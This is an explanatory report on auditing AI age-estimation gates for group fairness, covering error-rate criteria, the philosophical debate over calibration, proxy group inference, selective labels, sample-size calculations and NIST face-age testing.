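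Filbert, a student in the second section who got the wrong grade, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get one. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, since the same teacher would have graded the same paper in the same way. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer another group, it gives nobody grounds to complain of unfair treatment as a group member. Filbert can still complain that his own grade was wrong.

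Long also considers what equal rates would require if the decision conferred a benefit. Suppose a court gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had a higher rearrest rate, so equalizing false positives would mean requiring a higher score from them to get the money. If unequal rates were always unfair, fairness would give the court at least some reason to do this, but Long thinks it gives none.

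He explains the appeal of equal rates by comparing them to a lottery. If an organizer knew that 150 people were eligible for a trip but had to exclude 30, a fair lottery would give everyone the same chance. A court doesn't know who will reoffend, so it can't run such a lottery among the people who won't. This point is weaker for an age gate, because a user's age is already a fact when the gate decides, the user knows it, and the company could usually find it out by asking for an ID. Some of the uncertainty exists because the company chose to judge people by their behavior, perhaps for the good reason that checking everyone's ID would invade their privacy.

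### When calibrated scores conceal a problem

The common threshold is only as fair as the scores it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. A court using one threshold would be stricter with women. An age classifier that gives adults high scores for being active at 3 a.m. may make the same mistake about night workers. Long would also call that unfair, so both sides of the debate agree that some of the most likely failures of an age gate are unfair.

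A classifier that has learned almost nothing can also produce calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their zip code. If black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants in poorer areas. Similarly, an age classifier that can't judge age from conversations in Tagalog might give all 1,000 Tagalog writers a score of 0.12, because 120 of them are minors. Teen mode, with its threshold of 0.10, would then restrict all 880 adults, and the pause, with its threshold of 0.80, would miss all 120 minors. These scores are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor would need the error rates to see either problem.

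Corbett-Davies and Goel would also object to this classifier, because they want scores that use all the relevant information. But calibration doesn't show whether a company has tried hard enough to find that information. The incentive argument by Hardt and colleagues is strongest here.

A common threshold also depends on the judgment of whoever set the costs. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) criticizes most definitions of algorithmic bias for encoding the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. A company that fears lawsuits over minors may set *M* high and give little weight to the hours that adults spend on appeals. The single threshold it applies would then be too low for everybody.

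### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that fairness may require only one of 11 proposed statistical criteria, calibration within groups. He imagines people who are each randomly assigned to one of two rooms and randomly given a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

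In Room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and eight have coins labeled 0.125. In Room B, 10 have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest. Room A then gets nine heads from the first kind of coin and one from the second, while Room B gets six and four. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, but the predictor's results differ:

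| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of the two error rates | 3 | 1 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Nobody could make better predictions, and the predictor ignores the rooms. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair, so none of the measures in the table can be a requirement of fairness. The predictor does worse in Room B because more people there have coins close to 0.5. Unlike the conflicts in the previous section, this one arises even though the base rates are equal.

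Hedden allows that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness, and his argument is about predictions, not the decisions that people base on them. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reviews the examples of the coins and the graded papers and also finds no unfairness in either.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that Hedden picked an unusual kind of prediction. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but most classifiers judge a person using data about other people. Viganò and colleagues imagine a car insurance company that could set a driver's premium with either of two models. One learns only from that driver's own record, while the other learns from the records of many drivers, including people of the same age and gender. The researchers argue that using the second model needs a justification because it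 fails to treat the driver as an individual. Overall benefits may not justify using it unless the harm from mistakes is also proportionate between groups, which equalized odds might achieve.

An age gate clearly resembles the second model, since it infers one user's age from the habits of others. But the reply doesn't show that error rates must be equal. Philosophers dispute whether using statistics about other people wrongs anyone, and Viganò and colleagues offer the proportionality condition as a plausible assumption. They claim only that Hedden hasn't ruled out equalized odds for such classifiers, and they leave open which measure fairness requires.

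There is a more direct reply. Hedden himself points out that being in a room has no influence on anyone's coin, but night work does influence the signals an age gate uses. The classifier would be more likely to classify a nurse as an adult if she moved to day shifts, whereas Filbert's paper would stay the same if he changed sections. So the nurse has a reason to prefer another group, which Filbert lacked, and Long's argument doesn't answer her complaint. An auditor can test for this by changing only the signal and keeping the person's age fixed, for example by shifting the recorded hours of an adult's account and scoring it again. If the score drops, night work is raising that adult's risk.

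Other philosophers doubt that even calibration is required. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and sees little reason to treat algorithms differently. Replacing calibration with a weaker requirement wouldn't end the conflict with equal error rates. One candidate, base rate tracking, requires only that differences in groups' average scores match the differences in their base rates. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved that base rate tracking is also incompatible with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

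Calibration has a practical use in an age gate. If a score of 0.40 corresponds to a different probability for night workers than for other users, a single threshold holds the two groups to different standards. But scores can be calibrated for night workers and for second-language writers and still be miscalibrated for second-language writers who work nights.

### Total harm and the worst-off group

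An auditor can also set equality aside and ask how much harm a gate does, or how badly it treats the group that fares worst. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them. Consider three versions of a gate that each miss 12 of 100 minors:

| | Night workers wrongly restricted, of 90 | Other adults wrongly restricted, of 810 | Total |
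|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 18 (20%) | 27 (3.3%) | 45 |
| Version B | 9 (10%) | 81 (10%) | 90 |
| Version C | 8 (8.9%) | 49 (6.0%) | 57 |

If every false restriction is equally bad, version A does the least harm. Version B gives both groups equal rates. Version C is best for night workers, the group that does worst under version A. Choosing B over C for the sake of equality would be levelling down, because both groups do worse under B.

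The choice between A and C is harder. Version C wrongly restricts 10 fewer night workers but 22 more of the other adults. It does less total harm only if a false restriction hurts a night worker more than 2.2 times as much as it hurts someone else. Replacing teen mode with the pause makes each false restriction more harmful for both groups, so it doesn't settle the choice unless night workers would lose more than others or find it harder to appeal. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off group could still prefer C at a lower ratio.

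Equal error rates can have very unequal effects when recourse works better for one group than another. Suppose teen mode wrongly restricts 5% of adults in each of two groups. A selfie check lifts the restriction for 95% of those adults in one group but only 60% in the other, perhaps because many members of the second group are blind and struggle to position the camera. Then 0.25% of adults in the first group remain restricted, compared with 2% in the second, which is eight times the rate. Long accepts that different thresholds can be right when errors harm some groups more than others. But a company may not know who is blind, and asking would create its own problems, so a check that works for blind users would be a better remedy.

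Hedden gives a general argument for this kind of remedy. If congestion pricing hurts poorer drivers, a city could cut their income tax instead of redesigning the charge. Similarly, a company could let people download their work before a pause takes effect, which would remove much of the harm without changing either error rate.

Auditors who count harm must also decide whose benefits can offset it. According to Hellman, the legal scholar Aziz Huq would ask whether a criminal justice tool does more good than harm to a minority group as a whole, including crime victims and others whom the tool never scores. A company could similarly argue that a strict gate is good for Spanish speakers overall because it protects their children. Hellman thinks the comparison should include only the people whom the system scores in each group. Her view suits the pause better, since protecting somebody else's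 child doesn't restore an adult's lost manuscript. The wider view is more persuasive for teen mode, where an adult may lose a few minutes and a child may benefit greatly.

### Whether a mild restriction is an injury

A company could object that putting an adult in teen mode harms nobody. The adult keeps the account, takes a selfie and carries on. If that is all that happens, the objection is good, and a gap between 3% and 5% may not deserve much of an auditor's time. Even the false alarms at airports in Hellman's example do more harm, since they can involve a loss of privacy and some stigma.

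The objection fails when the same people are wrongly restricted again and again. Suppose an adult uses 10 services, each with a false restriction rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, about 40% of adults will experience at least one, and few will experience more than two. If all 10 services react to late-night use, the same 5% of adults may have to prove their age 10 times, while each company would see only the small inconvenience it caused. Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but he accepts that errors can do compounding harm as they become more common in a community. He also warns that other people may draw harmful generalizations from a high rate. Either effect would justify a higher threshold for the affected group.

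Being mistaken for a child can also be insulting, particularly for adults whom others already treat as children because of a disability or the way they write. Hedden argues that a belief may wrong someone even before anyone acts on it, and gives the example of a 1995 dinner hosted by the African American historian John Hope Franklin, where a woman mistook him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat. A classifier has no such belief, but its message can still insult the user. A notice saying that the company couldn't confirm a user's age is easier to accept than one saying that a child seems to be using the account.

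### Choosing a measure

These arguments leave unequal error rates as evidence that needs explaining, and they make the size of the harm central to what a company should do about it. An auditor can turn this into a procedure:

1. List the harms of each error, including what remains after a selfie, an ID check or an appeal. Note which harms are reversible and how long reversal takes. Include the harm that the restriction does to minors.
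2. Say who bears each harm. Separate the adults from the minors in every group, and look for groups in which recourse often fails or the same users face repeated restrictions.
3. Choose the primary measure, normally the rate of the error that does the most serious lasting harm. Make the choice before seeing the results, so that the company can't pick a measure it happens to pass.
4. Report the other measures as well. Check calibration near the threshold in each group, and use it to investigate any gap in the primary measure. Inflated scores, uninformative scores and a different distribution of risk call for different responses.

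The two gates lead to different choices:

| | Teen mode with a selfie exit | Pause that loses work |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious lasting harm | A missed minor sees harmful material | An adult permanently loses work |
| Who bears it | Minors whom the classifier takes for adults | Adults who can't overturn the pause |
| Primary measure | Missed restriction rate, by group and age | Share of adults in each group who lose their work |
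| Other measures to report | False restriction rate, adults still restricted after a week, precision, calibration | False restriction rate before appeals, missed restriction rate, precision, calibration |

The choice of error rate for teen mode assumes that the selfie check works. If it fails for many adults in some group, the share of that group's adults who remain restricted should become a second primary measure. The choice for the pause assumes that a missed minor faces a moderate risk. If the service exposes 13-year-olds to grave harm, the missed restriction rate for that age group needs its own limit, and the company has a stronger reason to preserve paused accounts until every appeal is over.

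## Finding the groups, the true answers and enough cases

To compare false restriction rates for night workers and other adults, an auditor needs to know who works nights, who is an adult, and how the gate treated a large enough sample of each group. Companies seldom record users' shifts, first languages or disabilities, and for most accounts the only age they have is the one the user typed in at sign-up.

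### Starting from the signals

Discrimination law offers a ready-made list of groups, such as race, sex and religion, but night workers and new users are not on it. An auditor can find the groups an age gate is likely to misjudge by taking each signal in turn and asking whom it would mislead. The table does this for the four signals on OpenAI's help page:

| Signal | Adults who could look young | Minors who could look adult |
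|---|---|---|
| General topics | Teachers, parents helping with homework, adults finishing school | Teens who care for a relative or help run a family business |
| Times of day | Night workers, people at home in the afternoon because of illness | Homeschooled teens active during school hours |
| How and when the account is used | People who work in short bursts because of pain or fatigue | Teens who share a parent's account |
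| Age of the account | Recent immigrants, people replacing a lost account | Teens who took over an older sibling's account |

These entries are guesses for the audit to test. Auditors can find more through support tickets and disability organizations. They should also check combinations, since a nurse who has just immigrated, works nights and is studying for a school certificate could trigger three of the four signals at once.

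Legally protected groups still belong in the audit because a neutral-looking signal can stand in for membership in one of them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Dutch student finance agency DUO chose which grant recipients to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. It did not use ethnicity in the scores, but they contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and the problem went unnoticed for over 10 years. The government apologized in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

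### Asking people which groups they belong to

The most direct method is an opt-in panel. Users tell the auditor their working hours, languages and disabilities, and agree to let the auditor see how the gate treated them. However, volunteers differ from everyone else. If the invitation appears inside the app, it will miss the people the audit most needs, those whose accounts the company has paused.

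Answering also means giving up some privacy, since a file that links accounts to disabilities could leak or be used for something else. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes a way to get group totals without creating such a file. Instagram users in the US could answer a question about their race or ethnicity on an outside survey provider's site, where they were identified only by a random number. The provider split each answer into pieces that reveal nothing until they are all added together, just as 1 can be split into 412, −905 and 494. It sent the pieces to several outside institutions, including Northeastern University. Meta then uploaded its classifier's encrypted outputs, and the institutions jointly computed the total for a group, added random noise and returned a single number.

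A company could ask about night work in the same way and learn how many confirmed adults who work nights its gate had restricted. The noise protects individuals but can obscure the count for a small group. If the gate wrongly restricted 20 people and the noise typically shifts the total by 10, the result is nearly useless. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*, which examines a related technique, warns that some design choices weaken the privacy protection. An auditor should ask how much noise the company adds and how often it can query the same answers.

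### Guessing who belongs to a group

When they cannot ask, auditors often infer group membership from other data. The best-known method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. The probability that someone with surname *s* in area *g* belongs to group *r* is proportional to

Pr(*r* given *s*) × Pr(*g* given *r*)

The first factor in Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) comes from census tables of surnames, and the second is the share of the group's members who live in the person's area. US regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company.

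Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain why such estimates can exaggerate a gap. In their example, a bank approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighborhood has 100 applicants. Group *a* makes up 70 of them in the rich neighborhood and 30 in the poor one, and the rest belong to group *b*. The true approval rates are 70% for group *a* and 30% for group *b*, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighborhood would estimate rates of 100% for *a* and 0% for *b*, a gap of 100 points, because this method counts the approved members of *b* as *a* and the rejected members of *a* as *b*.

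An auditor who infers night work from late-night use would make the same mistake, because the gate may also react to late-night use. Chen and colleagues suggest counting each person fractionally, so that an applicant in the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a member of *a* and 0.3 of a member of *b*. In this example, that recovers the true 40-point gap. The method works here because the bank treats the two groups identically within each neighborhood, but it fails when members of different groups with the same proxy value fare differently. On real mortgage data, the fractional method tended to understate the gap, while assigning each person to a single group generally overstated it by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off.

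Proxies can also hide a gap, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the decision, each inferred group is a mixture of the true groups, and the measured difference between them shrinks. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 adults work nights, and that the gate restricts 12% of them and 4% of the rest. A proxy labels 500 people as night workers and is right about 300. It classifies 96% of the 10,000 correctly, but the measured restriction rates are 8.8% and 4.2%, so the gap falls from 8 percentage points to less than 5. In North Carolina insurance data, where Xin and colleagues could compare the proxy with self-reported race, the proxy's errors also varied with neighborhood conditions and could either shrink or inflate the estimated gaps.

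*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, a 2026 paper, shows by counterexample that equal treatment of proxy groups does not imply equal treatment of the true groups, so finding no gap between proxy groups proves little about the true groups. For example, if late-night use is the proxy for night work, a gate could restrict 10% of late-night users and 10% of daytime users, and everyone it restricted could still be a night worker. An auditor who has to use a proxy should check it against a smaller sample of people who stated their group, and report a range instead of a single figure. Guessing a user's group also creates a privacy problem, because a company that infers a disability creates a sensitive record that the user never agreed to provide.

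### Searching for groups nobody named

Software can look for badly treated groups without demographic data. The tool that Holstege and colleagues applied to DUO starts with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly picks the cluster whose members' treatment varies most and splits it by their characteristics, stopping when the new clusters would be too small. On data from 2014 it produced three clusters, in which DUO had rated 50%, 19% and 3% of the students as high risk. Students in the 50% cluster were more likely to be in vocational education and, on average, lived closer to their parents.

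The researchers then checked the clusters against totals from the national statistics office and estimated that 41% of students in the worst-treated cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. The search had therefore helped identify the group that suffered the discrimination. Because a search like this will find patterns in noise if it runs long enough, the researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%.

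To audit an age gate, the auditor has to run the tool only on confirmed adults. Otherwise it would mostly find teenagers, whom the gate is supposed to restrict. The tool also can't find a group whose members have nothing in common in the recorded data, which may be true of many disabled users.

A company whose classifier screens for misuse may have thousands of wrongly flagged messages without knowing what they have in common. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested software that selects errors, mainly those it is least certain about, for a person to label as fitting a particular pattern or not. It achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels on several kinds of error in toxic comment detection.

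### Where true ages and intentions come from

Every error rate compares the gate's decision with the right answer, and each source of right answers has its own flaws:

| Source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Birth date typed at sign-up | Minors who want full access give a false one |
| ID check | Leaves out adults who have no accepted ID or refuse to show it |
| Selfie check | Produces another estimate, with errors of its own |
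| Account linked to a parent | Teens who accept supervision may behave unlike those who hide their age |
| Reviewer's judgment of a flagged request | The reviewer sees the words but not the purpose |
| Test requests written for a known purpose | The writers may not write as real users do |

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the first source. It describes software that estimates age from enrollment photos in Aadhaar, India's national identity program, so that staff can investigate people whose faces don't fit the birth dates they declared. The researchers trained and tested the software on those same declared dates. If a 16-year-old had registered as 19, the test treated 19 as correct and counted an estimate of 16 as an error. The researchers acknowledge that the label is "the record under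 audit", so their accuracy figures measure agreement with that record rather than with people's real ages. They advise reporting results separately by the source of the birth date and checking whether each person's records agree with one another.

A company that tests an age gate against sign-up birth dates has the same problem, and it can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist. Imagine a gate that wrongly restricts 2% of adults and catches 88% of minors in every group. The company tests it on accounts registered to adults and assumes that all the holders are adults. If 5% of the holders in one group are minors who lied, the apparent false restriction rate is

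0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 88% = 6.3%

If only 1% of the holders in another group lied, the apparent rate there would be 2.9%. The auditor would report that the gate wrongly restricts adults in the first group more than twice as often, when it actually restricts adults in both groups at the same rate and has caught more minors in the first group.

Hand-made labels can have the same effect. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested speech recognition in India using transcripts by the kind of annotators AI firms typically hire. The software appeared to perform differently for urban and rural speakers, but the difference disappeared after a rigorous and expensive cleaning of the transcripts.

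Errors in the labels can also hide a real gap. If reviewers misread nurses' shorthand and mark harmless questions about overdoses as dangerous, the gate's wrongful refusals will look correct. A company can check for this by having two people review the same requests independently and comparing how often they disagree in each group. But two reviewers can share the same misunderstanding, so agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

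### Counting only the adults who verify

At DUO, investigators had established the true answer for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the data, about 1%. Holstege and colleagues therefore used demographic parity, which needs no true answers. An auditor who wants to measure error rates faces the problem of *selective labels*, where the true answer is known only for some users, who are not typical of the rest.

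Adults who verify their age with OpenAI are a self-selected group. Some do it to leave the teen version and others to stop having their age predicted, so an auditor also needs a record of how the classifier labeled each person before they verified.

The table shows how this selection can reverse the ranking of two groups in an imaginary company's data. Among users placed in teen mode, night workers verify their age less often than day workers, perhaps because the selfie check works badly in dim light.

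| | Day workers | Night workers |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly restricted | 300 | 600 |
| True false restriction rate | 3% | 6% |
| Wrongly restricted adults who verify | 240 (80%) | 180 (30%) |
| Other adults who verify | 970 (10%) | 940 (10%) |
| Rate among verified adults | 240 of 1,210, or 19.8% | 180 of 1,120, or 16.1% |

Night workers are twice as likely as the other adults to be wrongly placed in teen mode, yet their error rate in the verified data is lower. Both measured rates are also far too high, because adults in teen mode have more reason to verify their age than adults with full access. Dividing the confirmed mistakes by all 10,000 adults would make the rates too low and still rank the groups wrongly, with 1.8% for night workers and 2.4% for the others.

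*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats this as a missing-data problem and describes two common fixes: reweighting the known cases and extrapolating to the unknown ones. To reweight, the company would need to know what share of wrongly restricted night workers verify. If it knew the share was 30%, it could divide 180 by 0.3 to recover the true 600. But it can't know the share, because the unverified accounts in teen mode include both adults and minors. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses using a model to predict the missing answers. For an age gate, such a model would probably rely on many of the same signals as the gate and repeat its mistakes.

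The company can at least calculate the minimum and maximum number of wrongful restrictions. Suppose the gate has restricted 1,000 night workers' accounts, and 180 of the holders have proved they are adults. Between 180 and 1,000 of those restrictions were wrongful. If the gate has also restricted 700 day workers' accounts, and 240 of those holders have proved they are adults, the range is 240 to 700. These ranges overlap, so the company can't tell from its records which group has more wrongful restrictions.

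The company could estimate how many of the 820 unverified night workers are adults by picking 205 of them at random and establishing the age of everyone picked. It would expect to find about 105 adults, which implies 420 among the 820, or 600 in total. It would have to offer several ways of proving age and probably pay people to take part, because the sample is meant to reach those who ignored the first email.

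Missed restrictions are harder to count. A minor with full access has no reason to report the error, so the company would have to sample unrestricted accounts at random. Minors may be rare among those accounts, and the company would have to persuade them to reveal their age even though they would lose full access by doing so.

### How many people an audit needs

Two groups can show different error rates by luck alone. The usual approach is to accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists and to require an 80% chance, called *power*, of detecting a difference of a chosen size. For true rates *p* and *q*, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

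*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling a false restriction rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 entitled users per group, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. In both cases one rate is twice the other, and the auditor would expect about 23 errors in one group and 46 in the other, so the number of observed errors limits the audit.

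The formula counts only people to whom the error rate applies. For missed restriction rates, these are minors, and if minors make up 2% of accounts, a random sample would need 57,000 accounts to include 1,140 of them. Adding people to the larger group reduces the number needed from the smaller group only up to a point. Even if the auditor knew that the rate for other adults was exactly 2%, detecting a rate of 4% among night workers would still take roughly 750 night workers.

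Repeated observations of the same person add less information than observations of new people. If 50 nurses each send 200 requests, the outcomes of each nurse's requests will be correlated because each nurse writes in a consistent way. With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 requests provide about as much information as 480 independent ones.

After the audit, a confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the data. In the first section's example, the gate wrongly restricted 18 of 90 night workers and 27 of 810 other adults. The 95% interval is about 13% to 29% for the night workers' 20% error rate, about 10 to 26 percentage points for the difference between the groups, and about 3.4 to 10.5 for the ratio of their rates. The gap is clearly real, but the evidence isn't precise enough to say that night workers face six times the risk.

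A group with no observed errors also needs a confidence interval. If the gate restricted none of 60 blind adults, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of people.

A small enough audit will nearly always fail to find a difference between two groups, so finding none doesn't show that their error rates are equal. A company that wants to claim equality should choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and show that all the plausible differences lie inside it. If both true rates are 2%, an audit needs about 3,360 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this, nearly three times as many as it needs to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

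### Many groups and small groups

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the gate treats all the groups identically and the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, this raises the sample needed to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one from about 1,140 to about 2,170 per group.

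*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers methods that suit overlapping groups better. They use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples at random from the audit data, allowing repeats. Recalculating every group's gap in each sample shows how much the gaps vary by chance. A disabled night worker who appears twice in a sample counts twice in both groups, so the method accounts for the overlap. Because the gaps for very small groups vary so much that they would widen the margin of error for every group, the method rescales the calculation by group size.

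Cherian and Candès separate two tasks. *Certifying* means stating limits on the gaps that hold for all groups at once, for example with 95% confidence. *Flagging* means listing groups that seem to be badly served, while limiting the expected share of false entries. They are more lenient about flagging because wrongly declaring a model fair does more damage than wrongly raising a concern. In the COMPAS data, they examined 58 groups formed by combining race, gender and age. They flagged those whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, limiting the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%.

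Each characteristic added to a group's definition can sharply reduce the number of people in a sample who fit it. If 10% of adults work nights, 15% write in a second language and 15% are disabled, and these traits are independent, only about one adult in 440 has all three. A random sample would need about 500,000 adults to include 1,140 of them. Only 26 of the 192,096 people in the Aadhaar study's test set were transgender, too few for the researchers to report a result. They recommend deliberately sampling the groups an audit will examine.

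An audit can list the result for a group of 26 as "not established" instead of dropping the group or reporting its raw rate without an interval. This gives the company a reason to find more members of the group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2024 paper, argues for fairness measures based on hypothesis tests, partly because such measures encourage companies to gather more data about small groups.

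### Getting more from fewer queries

Outside auditors often have to pay for each query to a model, so researchers have looked for ways to choose the most informative queries. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues train two stand-in models that match the answers the real model has given so far. One makes the gap between two groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the real model on the cases where the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats this until the range of possible gaps is narrow enough.

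They measured the gap between groups in how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. On a hate-speech detector that the researchers had given a large bias, their method needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling by group. The reduction was smaller when GPT-4.1-mini identified people's professions from biographies. The method then needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 to get within 0.02, and 148 instead of 212 to get within 0.05.

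These savings would help with a misuse gate that returns a score for each request, but much less with an age gate. The method assumes that the auditor already knows the right answers and everyone's group, which are hard to get in an age audit. ChatGPT also doesn't show users an age score, and each "query" about age requires an account with a history of use, which may take weeks to build.

A company might also recognize an audit and behave better during it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that still works when the model's owner falsifies some answers, provided the chance of falsification stays below one half. The method measures demographic parity, so it can't distinguish wrongful restrictions from correct ones.

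Auditors with small samples can also pool them. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that organizations exchange only their counts, which keeps sensitive queries private. They recommend adding up the counts instead of averaging each organization's gap, because the organizations may have tested very different mixes of people. Adding is safe only if the combined sample resembles the real users, as this invented example shows:

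| | Night workers restricted | Other adults restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Charity 1 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Charity 2 | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Combined | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) |

Both charities found that night workers fare worse, but the combined figures show the opposite, because most of the night workers came from the charity whose members the gate seldom restricts. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If the mix of people the charities recruited differs from the mix among real users, the combined gap results from how they recruited, and they should reweight their counts to match the real mix before adding them.

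Pooling also lets dishonest participants distort the audit. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, adding two who invented their counts was enough to make a biased model look fair. To counter this, Biswas and colleagues collect counts in rounds and give less weight to any auditor whose reports are inconsistent over time.

### What a company, a regulator and an outsider can measure

| | Company | Regulator or appointed auditor | Outsider |
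|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and threshold | Has them | Can see them if it has the power to demand them | Can't see them |
| The gate's decisions | All accounts | All accounts in the company's records | Volunteers' accounts and test accounts |
| True ages | Verified users, plus any random follow-up | The same, and may be able to order a follow-up | Volunteers who show documents |
| Group membership | Little without a survey or proxy | May be able to use official statistics | Volunteers' own answers |
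| Main weakness | Chooses what to measure and publish | Relies on the company's records | Small samples that may be unrepresentative |

Only the company can easily study very rare errors, because only it has millions of accounts to start from. An appointed auditor can check the company's work but may inherit its methods. For example, Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verifies fairness figures for Meta's housing ads under an agreement with the US Justice Department. Meta estimates users' race with BISG and a 50% threshold. Chen and colleagues showed that assigning people to groups by a threshold can distort the measured gap between those groups, and verifying that Meta followed the agreed method doesn't remove that distortion.

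A legal settlement can also define what counts as an error. In August 2026 a US federal judge entered a consent judgment that limits errors in Meta's age checks and requires review by an independent auditor, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. Meta has two years to reduce "false positives" to 3% for users aged 13 to 15 and 10% for those aged 16 or 17, according to *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026). A false positive here is a minor whom the system identifies as an adult (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*), so the limits apply to minors whom the system fails to restrict.

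IAPP's *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens* points out that the settlement doesn't count minors who trick the check, while New York's rules count inconclusive results as false positives. Suppose that out of 1,000 minors, the check mistakes 30 for adults and is inconclusive for 20, and another 50 get through with a parent's ID. The false positive rate is 3% if the auditor counts only the mistaken identifications and 5% if the auditor adds the inconclusive results, but at least 80 minors, or 8%, got in.

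Outsiders can measure some false restriction rates without OpenAI's help, because ChatGPT's account settings show users whether the system treats them as under 18 or as 18 and over. A university could recruit 1,140 night workers and 1,140 other adults, check their ages from documents, and ask them what the setting shows. That would be enough to tell a 2% false restriction rate from a 4% one, though telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 47,000 people. The university should recruit people before mentioning wrongful restrictions, so that those with a grievance aren't more likely to join. It should also ask whether they have verified their age and, if so, whether the gate had restricted them first, because the setting shows wrongly restricted adults as correctly classified once they verify.

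## Auditing face age estimation

The selfie check that can release an adult from teen mode is also a classifier, because software estimates the person's age from the photograph and applies a threshold. It is easier to audit than a prediction from chat habits, because the auditor mainly needs photographs of people whose ages are known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has millions of these photographs and tests any developer's software on them for free.

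### NIST's photographs and groups

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, published the first results, for six algorithms and about 11 million photographs. Developers can keep submitting new versions, and by August 2025 the results covered 33 algorithms. The photographs come from four sources:

| Source | How officials took the photographs | Photographs of people aged 18–24 |
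|---|---|---|
| Visa | At US consulates in Mexico | About 858,000 |
| Mugshot | After arrests in the United States | About 377,000 |
| Border | With a webcam, often at an angle or in poor light | About 236,000 |
| Application | At US immigration offices, with a plain background and glasses removed | About 112,000 |

None of these is a selfie taken at home on a phone, and the source of the photograph can greatly affect an algorithm's error. One algorithm, inbut-000, was off by an average of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. NIST also doesn't test live sessions, in which a person can move and try again. Its results can help a company choose software, but they don't replace a test of the company's own selfie check.

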